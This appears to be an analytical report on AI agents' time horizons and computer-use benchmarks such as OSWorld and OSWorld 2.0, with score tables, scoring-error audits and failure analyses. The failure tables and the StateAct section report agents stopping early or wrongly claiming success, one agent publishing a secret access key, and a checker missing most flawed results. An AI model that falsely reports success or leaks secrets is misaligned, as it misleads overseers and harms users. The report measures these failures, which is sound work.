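The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly than those of the other systems in the comparison, doubling about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows about 3.5-fold in three years, while a software horizon doubling every seven months would grow about 35-fold.

This is the only result in the comparison that concerns AI acting in the physical world, and it supports only limited conclusions because it covers one company's product. Many observers consider Waymo, a rival, to be well ahead, but Waymo publishes data on crashes and injuries and not on how often a human has to take over, so a comparable trend could not be calculated for it. The driving system is also specialised, so its rate of improvement is weak evidence of how quickly general models will learn to work in a kitchen or a workshop.

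### Video, where length is a poor guide

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the AI. Nguyen and Fithian state that the success rate has to fall steadily as human time rises, or there may be no single length at which it crosses 50%. On video benchmarks, where a model answers a question about a clip, length barely predicted difficulty.

Finding one event in an hour of film may take a model no more steps than finding it in five minutes. A person does not have to watch the whole hour either, because they can skip through the recording or search a transcript. The video's length is therefore also a poor measure of human effort.

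Using the formula to calculate a horizon anyway would give a misleading result. For a model that scores 85%, a slope of 0.6 puts the horizon at about seven times the typical task length, while a slope of 0.1 puts it at more than 100,000 times that length. The larger number would result from the flatness of the curve and would not show that the model can follow films that last for years.

Plausible stand-ins for difficulty can fail outside video too. METR's January note mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Price ought to track hours of work, and the note doesn't explain the result. Evidently, human effort doesn't always predict AI difficulty even within software, so the link needs checking for each benchmark.

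### How sound the 40 to 100 times figure is

Kwa and Cheng call each estimate noisy. In different places, they describe the computer-use horizon as 40 to 100 times, about 50 times and about 100 times shorter than the software horizon. With a software horizon of 100 minutes, that puts the computer-use horizon between 1 and 2.5 minutes.

The software estimates are also uncertain. METR's usual error is about a factor of two in each direction, so a ratio of 56 could be anywhere from 28 to 112, and "dozens of times shorter" is about as precise as the evidence allows. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing.

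A more specific weakness is that Kwa and Cheng had no task-level results for OSWorld, so they had to assume that the slope, β, was 0.6. The effect of this assumption depends on the agent's score. The table repeats the simplified calculation with three slopes for the best agent in the original OSWorld paper of April 2024, which scored 12.24%, and for an agent that scored 42% in July 2025.

| Assumed β | Horizon at 12.24% | Horizon at 42% | Implied doubling time |
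|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 seconds | 73 seconds | 2.7 months |
| 0.6 | 16 seconds | 107 seconds | 5.5 months |
| 1.0 | 39 seconds | 124 seconds | 9.1 months |

The 2025 horizon changes by less than a factor of two across the table, because a score near 50% places the horizon near the typical task length whatever slope is assumed. The 2024 horizon changes by a factor of about 24. The choice of slope therefore affects the estimated rate of improvement much more than the size of the gap, which is fairly robust. Kwa and Cheng found that computer use was improving at a rate similar to the other domains, but an equally plausible slope would have made the improvement look much faster or much slower.

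Xie and colleagues published one breakdown of success rates by how long tasks took people, for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. It succeeded on 16.8% of tasks that took people under a minute, 13.1% of those that took one to three minutes and 4.6% of longer ones. With the same guesses about typical times as before, the average slope is about 0.43. That would put the 42% agent's horizon at about a minute and a half and the ratio at about 65. This is limited evidence because it comes from one weak model, but it suggests the assumed slope was not wildly wrong.

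### Two years behind

Kwa and Cheng also put computer use about two years behind the intellectual domains. A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Software agents' time horizons would grow that much in 19 to 24 months at the 109-day doubling time that METR's original suite gave for models released since 2024, or in three years or more at the long-run doubling time of 207 days.

Earlier software horizons suggest that computer use trails software by a delay at the longer end of the range. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 already had a software horizon of about five minutes. If the computer-use horizon was 1.8 minutes in July 2025, it was still shorter than the software horizon had been 28 months earlier.

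However, equal ratios between time horizons may not mean equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of task lengths over which the difficulty of software tasks stays roughly flat, and about two-thirds of the doublings between 1.8 and 100 minutes fall in that range. If computer tasks had a similar range, agents could cross much of the gap with a modest improvement, but nobody had the data to tell whether such a range existed.

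### Whether poor vision explains the gap

METR's January note gives poor perception as one reason computer-use horizons were so short. There is good evidence that agents had trouble with the screen in OSWorld, including frequent mouse-click errors. But the explanation doesn't fit WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, which the comparison also placed in the visual computer-use group.

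In the baseline tests in *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023), the agents read each page as text instead of looking at it. The text was an accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's links, buttons and other elements, each with a number. To put a product in a shopping basket, an agent found the line for "Add to Cart" and gave the command to click on its number. The best agent, based on GPT-4, still completed only 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

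Some of the failures had nothing to do with perception. When GPT-4 was instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible, it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models lacked the ability to explore actively and recover from mistakes. WebArena can also supply screenshots, so poor vision may have held back some later agents, but any agent with this problem could use the text instead.

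OSWorld's results give a rough estimate of how much vision mattered in 2024. GPT-4V scored 5.26% from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also had the accessibility tree. With a slope of 0.6, that is nearly a threefold increase in horizon, far short of a factor of 40. The tree is long and an imperfect substitute for good vision, so better vision might have helped more than this. Even so, the 40-fold figure is best read as a gap in the ability to operate software, with poor vision as one of several causes.

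### The people who set the scale

A horizon is proportional to the human times used to calculate it, and the reported times for web tasks vary a good deal. Zhou and colleagues reported an average of 110 seconds for WebArena, while Xie and colleagues found a median of 35.38 seconds when they timed students on a sample of 100 WebArena tasks. The two results are compatible, because the average is usually higher than the median for data like these and different people took part. But using 110 seconds as the typical task length would give a horizon about three times as long as using 35.38 seconds.

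People's own failures also make the ratio harder to interpret. The OSWorld students completed 81% of tasks that took one to three minutes but only about half of the longer ones. The formula applied to the agent's 42% score would convert the students' overall score of 72.36% to a horizon of about eight minutes, only 4.4 times the agent's. On METR's software tasks, the human testers had a horizon of about an hour and a half, close to that of the best agents in mid-2025.

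Agents were therefore behind the people who took each test by a factor of four or five on OSWorld and roughly level with them on software. Both human figures are uncertain, because METR considers its testers' horizon artificially low and the OSWorld students were new to the programs. The gap still looks much smaller than 40 to 100 times, because this comparison accounts for OSWorld's tasks being short and people often failing them too.

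### Reuse of the figure since 2025

The ratio describes the agents and benchmarks of mid-2025, but later papers often present it as current. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still gives it in the present tense. By then agents had passed 80% on a revised version of OSWorld, and time horizons on software tasks had also grown, so both numbers in the ratio were out of date.

Updating the comparison with newer OSWorld scores isn't straightforward. According to Epoch AI, a major revision in July 2025 changed most of the task instructions, and about 10% have changed again since. About 10% of the tasks also rely on live data. A rise in the score may therefore reflect clearer instructions as well as better agents.

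*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a successor with much longer tasks, came out in June 2026 and splits results by task length, which Kwa and Cheng could not do with the data they had. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that people were expected to finish in under 45 minutes, 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and none of the 17 longest. Success falls with length, but no model in the breakdown came near 50% even on the shortest group, so estimating a 50% horizon would mean extrapolating to tasks shorter than most of those in the benchmark.

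Human time was also a poor predictor of how hard short tasks were for agents. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents, which on average earned less than 30% of the available credit on them. Some of these require a quick reaction, such as closing a pop-up that moves around the screen, which is trivial for a person but difficult for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots.

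---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use page S7 because the researcher's question about whether it may be used is still open. I based the statements about the July 2025 re-analysis on your brief and the other pages, and the worked calculations are my own. If you clear S7, I can use it to add the per-domain horizons and the self-driving method.

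## Tests of agents that operate a computer through the screen

OSWorld was the main basis for the 2025 estimate that computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons. Since then, the best score by a single model has nearly doubled, and XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that built the benchmark, has repaired it and released a much harder successor. Agents now do better on the old tasks than the students who first attempted them, but in the results published so far they fully complete fewer than half of the new ones.

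### One task from start to check

OSWorld gives an agent a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Ubuntu Linux, with ordinary programs such as the LibreOffice office suite and the Chrome browser. In one task that Epoch AI describes, a spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom. The user complains that the cells are too big to click on and asks the agent to zoom out a little.

The agent gets this request and a picture of the screen. It replies with a few lines of Python that move the mouse, click or press keys. The scaffold runs the code and returns a new picture. Here, the agent might find the zoom slider at the bottom of the window, click to the left of its marker, see that more cells fit on the screen and report that it has finished.

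A scoring program then inspects the machine. For this task, it passes any run that lowered the zoom level, even if the agent shrank the sheet to an impractical 10%.

OSWorld scores only the final state, so an agent can reach it by any sequence of actions. A typical task needs about six actions if done efficiently, and only about 5% need more than 50. One of the longer tasks, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent passes by saying that the task can't be done. The full set has 369 tasks, but Xie and colleagues allow testers to leave out eight that depend on Google Drive, so many published scores cover 361.

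### The repair of July 2025

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before it released OSWorld in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, users still reported about 300 problems. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a team of about ten people then spent roughly two months fixing them.

Some tasks had stopped working because websites had changed. Shopping sites had begun to block automated visitors, and an internet speed test had dropped the export feature that one task relied on. Other tasks had never worked reliably. In one, the agent has to insert a picture at the cursor in a document. The set-up program puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, which works only if the word processor has finished loading.

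Scoring programs also rejected correct work. If a user asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs, an agent can reasonably change the blank line between them or leave it alone. XLANG Lab had not allowed for both, and dealt with many such cases by adding accepted answers.

XLANG Lab reports that it mostly rewrote scoring programs and changed instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI found that most of the instructions had changed.

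### From 12% to 86%

Scores have risen quickly even on the repaired version alone. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results in XLANG Lab's official records. The table combines some of these results with the best score from the original paper and the GPT-5.4 result that Future Humanism (2026) reported.

| Date | Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agent in the original paper (unrepaired tasks) | 12.2% |
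| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Developers can get higher scores by building a larger system around a model. In December 2025, a system from Simular that made ten attempts at each task scored 72.6%, just above the human rate of 72.4%. By July 2026, a system from Intelligence Indeed had reached 90.2%.

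The labs' own figures are close to the official ones. In June, R&D World (2026) collected scores from the labs' release documents and listed 85.0% for Fable 5, one point below the official result.

The human rate is a low standard, though. It comes from students who had never used the programs and who attempted the tasks before they were repaired. XLANG Lab reused the rate for the new version without testing people again. Faults that the team later fixed probably caused some of the students' failures. An agent that scores 75% on the repaired tasks may still be less capable than an office worker who uses LibreOffice every day.

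A high score also does not require a very capable general model. Holo3-35B, a specialised model that is small by 2026 standards, came within six points of Fable 5. Training aimed at this kind of short desktop job can evidently raise scores substantially.

OSWorld can also measure little further improvement. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of its tasks have errors serious enough to invalidate them. An agent that completed every valid task and failed every invalid one would score around 90%, which the best system already does.

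A time horizon calculated from such a score would be nearly meaningless. With the adjusted task length of 155 seconds and METR's formula, a score of 86% implies a horizon of nine minutes if the slope β is 1, 21 minutes if it is 0.6, and almost three hours if it is 0.3.

### Tasks that a script can do

Agents can pass many OSWorld tasks without using the screen much. One of Epoch AI's reviewers sorted every task by how much screen work it needs, and a second reviewer checked a random sample. They judged that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. One of these asks the agent to use the command line to force-quit a frozen word processor.

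In another 30% of tasks, a script can replace much of the clicking. One such task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. An agent can look at the screen once to see which file is open, then change the file with a few lines of Python instead of using the mouse and keyboard as a person would. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software libraries for editing spreadsheets even though its scaffold included no tool for running code. Systems with such tools scored considerably higher than those working only through the screen.

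In July 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, passed 43.9% of the tasks, so in principle all its successes could have been among the 45% that need little clicking. Fable 5 passed 86%. Even if that includes the full 45%, the other 41% must be tasks that do depend on the screen, and Fable 5 must have passed about three-quarters of those. Agents have therefore become much better at operating graphical programs, and the rise in scores isn't just due to better programming.

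### How often the verdict is wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Of these, 57 were OSWorld-Verified runs by three agents, and the other 93 came from four benchmarks of web tasks.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed each run, including the screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus a sample of 30 on which they had agreed. The human judgments decided the result for these runs, with a majority vote where the groups differed. For the other 46, the researchers accepted the models' shared answer.

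They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0%) were wrong. In 16 of these cases the agent had done what the user asked, and in the other seven the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failed runs examined | Correct work marked as failure | Broken task | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
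| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the scoring program rejected the answer. AssistantBench uses live websites. One agent looking for somewhere to eat ran into a search-engine error and then a test meant to block bots.

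The overall rate of wrong verdicts depends on who reviews them. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one AI model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one human group marked 20.2%. The samples from individual benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks. The researchers reviewed only runs scored as failures, so they could not tell how often a lax check, like the one in the zoom task, passes poor work.

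Even so, errors of this size would have mattered for the 2025 comparison. Suppose an agent scored 42% on OSWorld and its failures contained the same share of errors as the 57 examined runs. Counting the wrongly rejected work as successes and leaving out the broken tasks would raise the score to about 51%. The agent's horizon would grow from 1.8 to 2.7 minutes, and a software horizon of 100 minutes would be about 37 times as long instead of about 56. This correction can only raise the score, because nobody measured how many runs passed when they should have failed.

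As agents improve, faulty tasks probably make up a growing share of their failures, because better agents fail fewer valid tasks while the number of faulty tasks stays the same. If an agent fails 14% of OSWorld tasks, errors in the benchmark may cause most of those failures.

### Longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab designed OSWorld 2.0 to replace the short tasks of the original OSWorld with whole pieces of work. A skilled user needs a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one of its 108 tasks, 48 times as long as in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 in the original.

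*OSWorld 2.0* describes a task in which the user asks for help with a travel expense claim. The company's guidelines are open on the screen, and the agent has to read them to find out which account codes to use and which documents to attach. The receipts and electronic tickets are in an email account, the card payments are on a bank's website, and the user's employee details appear only in an earlier claim. The agent has to match all of these and enter the results in an old-fashioned web form. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The records also conflict on one point that only the user can settle, so the agent should ask before submitting the claim.

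To make such tasks repeatable, XLANG Lab built its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. An AI model plays the user and answers questions from a limited set of facts. Scoring programs check the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, such as whether a form contains the right amount. An AI model judges what a program can't easily check, like whether an email's wording suits the occasion, but these judgments account for about 12% of the score. Before release, two people worked through each task to confirm that it was possible and that the checkpoints made sense.

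These tasks are closer to office work than anything in the original OSWorld, and they include several of the features that critics say METR's suite lacks, though these features are still uncommon. Only ten of the 108 tasks involve changes such as the new email, and only six test whether the agent asks the user at the right moment. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the programs from tutorials and manuals, so most of the workflows were not recorded from professionals at work. Each task also includes all the information needed to complete it, though the agent may have to search for it.

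### Why strict and partial scores differ so much

Epoch AI defines the benchmark's strict score as the percentage of tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint, and its partial score as the average share of checkpoints the agent passed per task. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had a strict score of 31.4% and a partial score of 68.3%.

Because a completed task earns full credit, the 31.4% of tasks that the agent completed contributed 31.4 points to its partial score. The remaining 36.9 points came from the 68.6% of tasks that it did not complete, so it earned an average of 54% of the credit on those. Some of them were surely only one checkpoint short of completion, while others were barely begun.

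A strict score can be low even when an agent rarely makes a mistake. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete only a third of the tasks. Real errors are not independent, however. At a 68% pass rate per checkpoint, independent errors would leave almost no task complete, but Opus 5 completed nearly a third. Its mistakes were concentrated in certain tasks, perhaps because one early mistake can cause the agent to fail many later checkpoints.

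Completion rates and partial scores can rank agents differently. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from medium to maximum reasoning, it completed nine tasks instead of ten, but its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both earned about 49% partial credit when they could combine several actions in one step, but Opus completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%.

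Whether the strict or the partial score is more useful depends on the work. An expense claim with one wrong account code fails the strict test, and the finance department might well send it back. But a user who checks the form could correct the code in a minute, and the agent would still have saved most of the effort. The partial score does not show how long corrections would take, since a missed checkpoint could result from a typing error or from getting the hardest decision in the task wrong.

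Neither score covers damage an agent does during a task, which the benchmark reports separately for some tasks. In one run, an agent successfully uploaded a software project but also published a secret access key stored in one of the project's files.

### Scores in late 2026

When OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. By December 5, Claude Opus 5 led the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, which the data company Snorkel AI hosts, with 44.3% under strict scoring and 77.7% with partial credit.

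Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% strict and 77.9% partial. Steel.dev, which tracks results from the labs and other testers, lists both figures from Anthropic's documentation, and Tabbit has the same numbers in its copy of Anthropic's table. Steel.dev also records Anthropic's note that it modified the tasks and the grading, so the scores are not directly comparable with results under the official settings.

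Even results for the same model vary widely. Opus 5 appears on the leaderboard with strict scores of both 31.4% and 44.3%, each at its maximum reasoning setting, and its score in Anthropic's table is 39.6%. XLANG Lab changed some tasks and grading rules between June and August, which may explain part of the difference, but the leaderboard does not show which release each run used. With only 108 tasks, a score of 41.7% from a single run has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

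The newest models have results on another revision, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives partial scores on the benchmark's offline set, and Steel.dev lists earlier scores for some of the same models.

| Model | Strict, OSWorld 2.0 | Partial, OSWorld 2.0 | Partial, OSWorld 2.1 offline set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 83.5% |
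| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% (offline subset) | 79.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% (offline subset) | – |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each score six or seven points higher on the new version than on the old one. Fable 5.2's 89.3% on the new version is 11 points higher than Fable 5.1's 77.9% on the old one, but the gap is only about half as large when both models are tested on the same version.

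Anthropic's comparison does not include GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 leads Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that Snorkel AI hosts, passing 47.5% of tasks against 46.9% for Fable 5.2. However, Agents' Last Exam is a weaker test of screen work because graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of its public tasks.

Agents have also become faster and cheaper at these workflows. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for its lower-scoring predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, Opus 4.8 achieved a strict score of 20.6% at a cost of about $72 per task. Simular, which helped develop the benchmark, has since reported 28.3% at $15.70 per task.

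### The gap between screen work and software work now

These scores allow a rough new estimate of the gap, though it is only the author's back-of-the-envelope calculation. It uses METR's formula with the same slope as the 2025 comparison, β = 0.6, and treats every OSWorld 2.0 task as if it took the median time of 1.6 hours. For Fable 5.1's strict score of 41.7%, the horizon is

h = 1.6 × 2^(ln(0.417 / 0.583) / 0.6) ≈ 1.1 hours.

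In November 2026, METR reported software horizons of up to 27 hours, about 25 times as long. The other strict scores give somewhat different results:

| Run | Strict score | Implied horizon | Software horizon is longer by | The same with β from 1.0 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 39 minutes | 42 times | 29 to 102 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 65 minutes | 25 times | 21 to 37 times |
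| Claude Opus 5, best result | 44.3% | 74 minutes | 22 times | 20 to 29 times |

On the best current results, the software horizon is therefore a little over 20 times as long as the computer-use horizon, less than half the 56 times that the simplified calculation gave for mid-2025. Since then, the software horizon has grown 16-fold, from about 100 minutes to 27 hours, while the computer-use horizon appears to have grown about 40-fold, from under two minutes to more than an hour. The second increase is less certain because it compares results from two benchmarks with very different tasks.

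The models in the comparison are not the same age. Fable 5.1 dates from the beginning of September, and METR's software figure from late November. If software horizons double about every three months, a two-month gap between the models would raise the ratio by about 60%. Adjusting for that gap would reduce the ratio from 25 to around 16.

The human times also exaggerate the gap, because METR timed people who were new to each task, whereas the OSWorld 2.0 times are for a skilled user. If newcomers needed twice as long, the computer-use horizon would double and the ratio would halve.

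The scoring rule has an even larger effect. METR counts a task as passed if the agent reaches a set standard, often one based on human results, but a strict pass on OSWorld 2.0 requires every checkpoint, and many people would miss one of 27 checkpoints. Using Fable 5.1's partial score of 77.9% in the formula instead would give a horizon of almost seven hours and reduce the gap to about a factor of four. That would overstate the horizon, since a partial score is not a success rate, but a pass mark somewhat below 100% would give a horizon between the strict and partial-score results.

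For Fable 5.2, the calculation requires a guess at the strict score, based on the partial score of 89.3%. Fable 5.1 earned an average of 62% of the credit on the tasks it did not complete. If Fable 5.2 did the same, its strict score would be about 72%, and the gap would be about six times. But this average has risen with each stronger model, from 43% for Opus 4.8. If it reached 80% for Fable 5.2, the strict score would be only about 47%, and the gap would be about 20 times. Both estimates of the gap assume that the offline tasks in OSWorld 2.1 take people as long as those in OSWorld 2.0.

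## Why agents fail at screen-based work

In 2024, agents often chose the right button but clicked in the wrong place. Misclicks still happen, but when the stronger models of 2026 fail at long workflows, it is more often because they lose track of the task, reason wrongly about it or submit work without checking it properly. These mistakes are harder to catch on a screen because it gives an agent less precise feedback than a terminal does.

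### The perceive-and-act loop

An agent that works through the screen repeats one cycle. The scaffold takes a screenshot and passes it to a vision-language model, a general model that takes in both text and images. The model interprets the screenshot, chooses an action and supplies coordinates for it. The scaffold then performs the action and takes another screenshot.

Xie and colleagues describe an agent that failed to centre the title of a document. It selected irrelevant words and opened irrelevant menus. Even this small job offers several chances for error:

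| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The picture shows the document and toolbar | The title is off-screen, or the picture is too coarse to read |
| Interpretation | The model identifies the title and sees whether it is selected | It mistakes another line for the title |
| Choice of action | The model decides to select the title, then press the centring button | It doesn't know the program and opens the wrong menu |
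| Coordinates | The model gives a point inside the button | The point lands on the button next to it |
| Execution | The scaffold clicks on that point | The screen has changed since the screenshot |
| New screenshot | The model sees that the title has moved | It doesn't notice that nothing happened |

Researchers use "grounding" to mean finding the right place on the screen to carry out an intention, such as "press the centring button". An agent in a terminal doesn't have this problem, because it types a file's exact name and gets exact text back. If it misspells a command, it usually gets an error message, but a misplaced click rarely produces one because a click is valid input wherever it lands.

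Terminals don't report every error, though. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists silently failing commands as one cause of agent failure, because an agent that misses the error continues with a false picture of the system. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software-engineering agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because the environment gave them rich feedback, while agents doing other terminal work noticed their errors but stayed stuck without such feedback. Software suites may therefore overstate agents' abilities partly because code is unusually easy to test.

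### Misreading and misclicking

In a sample of 550 failed attempts at OSWorld tasks, Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in more than 75%. The agents often wrote a correct plan and then clicked in the wrong place. A misclick could open an unrelated program or a pop-up, and the agents could seldom get back.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding separately from planning. A model gets one screenshot and one instruction, and only has to pick a point inside the right button, icon or label. People with at least five years' experience of the software recorded the 1,581 examples, most of them in professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD.

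The average target fills 0.07% of the screen. On a 2560 by 1440 pixel monitor, that is a square about 51 pixels wide. One of the tested models shrank the picture to 448 by 448 pixels, which left the target with about as many pixels as a square 12 pixels wide.

The best model in early 2025 found 18.9% of the targets. Li and colleagues raised the same grounding model's accuracy to 48.1%, without extra training, by having GPT-4o suggest where a target was likely to be so that the model could search enlarged parts of the picture. Much of the difficulty therefore came from finding something small in a large, crowded picture. In October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reported 52.8% for a small model that narrows its view step by step. These scores are too old to show how well the leading models of late 2026 can click.

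An agent can also click accurately on the wrong thing. Xie and colleagues saw Claude 3 Opus mistake column B of a spreadsheet for column C. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can act on what a user sees and describes, examined 604 failed runs by four models. In its ordinary computer-use setting, 90.2% of the failures came from choosing a website item that didn't match the user's description or picture. The benchmark focuses on this kind of matching, so the share would probably be lower in general office work.

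The 75% figure shows how common misclicks were, but some of those runs would have failed anyway. Dong and colleagues instead looked for the earliest mistake that caused each run to fail. They attributed only nine (7%) of the 122 genuine failures in their audit to grounding, compared with 35% to planning and 39% to checking and feedback. The audit used different agents and included many web tasks, so the difference between 75% and 7% doesn't measure progress. Identifying the causes also takes some judgment, and the two AI models that classified the runs agreed only moderately.

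*OSWorld 2.0* gives the most detailed figures for recent models. GPT-5.5 labelled the problems in all 108 runs by each of four models, and people then verified the labels. One run can have several problems, and a labelled problem didn't necessarily cause a failure.

| Problem present in the run | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the screen or missing a target | 20% | 46% | 53% | 61% |
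| Losing the goal or one of its constraints | 48% | 54% | 42% | 81% |
| Retrying repeatedly without progress | 56% | 91% | 81% | 95% |
| Stopping early or wrongly reporting success | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Ending with a result that is not exactly right | 85% | 84% | 90% | 95% |

Every model stopped too early more often than it had visual trouble. GPT-5.5 used code, files or programming interfaces for 78% of its activity, so it had fewer chances to misclick. Its low rate of visual trouble therefore doesn't show that it reads screens better than the other models.

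### Losing track over hundreds of steps

In one 493-step run on the travel expense task from OSWorld 2.0, the agent had to remember account codes it read at step 9 until it began filling in the new form around step 290. It submitted the claim but earned only 76% of the credit because it had entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left out some images from the supporting documents.

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes many such errors to how agents store information. An agent may write only a compressed summary in its notes, leaving out a detail that seemed minor at step 9 but that it needs at step 290.

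Screenshots add to the problem because they take up a lot of a model's context, the text and images it can use at one time, so scaffolds often discard old ones. In their main tests, Xie and colleagues gave agents only the three most recent observations and actions. A longer history helped agents when it included text about the screen, but not when it consisted only of screenshots.

Discarding a screenshot can also remove the evidence of an earlier mistake. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied 619 failed runs by six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on long desktop tasks. Recovery fell sharply once the screenshot that showed the original mistake had left the model's context. Agents then tended to fix its later effects instead. For example, an agent that had copied a wrong price into a spreadsheet might correct the total but leave the price.

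### Changes between screenshots

In OSWorld 2.0, an agent can correctly identify the close button on a moving pop-up and still miss it, because the pop-up moves while the model is choosing its action. More accurate grounding wouldn't solve this, since the coordinates were correct when the screenshot was taken.

Only six tasks in the benchmark depend on such movement. GPT-5.5 completed three, Opus 4.7 two and Sonnet 4.6 none. In one of its successes, a browser game, GPT-5.5 wrote a script that scanned the picture and pressed the keys. This avoided the delay, so the result shows little about whether the model itself could react in time.

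Other changes leave plenty of time to react, but the agent has to check for them. In a purchase-order task, team-chat messages change the budget and the approved vendor while the agent is working. Opus 4.7 missed an approval that arrived late. A faster loop wouldn't have helped unless the agent had also checked the chat again before finishing.

### Failing to check the result

The most common type of failure in the audit by Dong and colleagues was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 36 of the 122 genuine failures (29.5%). In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". It had found the button but didn't use the evidence that clicking it wasn't working.

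Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag many of these loops by looking for repeated actions and unchanged screenshots. They haven't tested the idea, and a slow-loading page could trigger a false alarm. Still, for some failures, improving the scaffold may help more than improving the agent's vision.

Recent agents still spend little effort correcting their own mistakes. In OSWorld 2.0, recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each model's activity. The models left most tasks incomplete, so the low share probably does not mean that they made few mistakes.

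A separate checker catches some kinds of error much better than others. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce agent system that includes one. The checker receives the user's instructions and access to the machine, but not the agent's account of its work. In one case, it found that the agent had saved only eight of 14 calendar events and sent the agent back to fix the problem.

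However, the checker passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It was good at catching missing or misplaced files, but when it worked out a value again from the same documents, it often repeated the agent's misinterpretation. Telling an agent to check its work may therefore achieve little if the agent has misunderstood the task.

### How small errors compound

If an agent makes a fatal error on a fraction e of its steps, and the errors are independent, its chance of finishing n steps without one is

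(1 − e)ⁿ.

If it notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, the chance becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

With about 30 steps for an original OSWorld task and 300 for one in OSWorld 2.0, the chances of success are as follows:

| Errors per step | 30 steps, no repair | 300 steps, no repair | 300 steps, half repaired | 300 steps, 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% | 5% | 22% | 74% |
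| 2% | 55% | 0.2% | 5% | 55% |

An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps will probably finish a short task but almost certainly fail a long one. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it does about as well on a 300-step task as it would on a 30-step task without repairs. Better recovery can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many errors, although repairs take extra steps.

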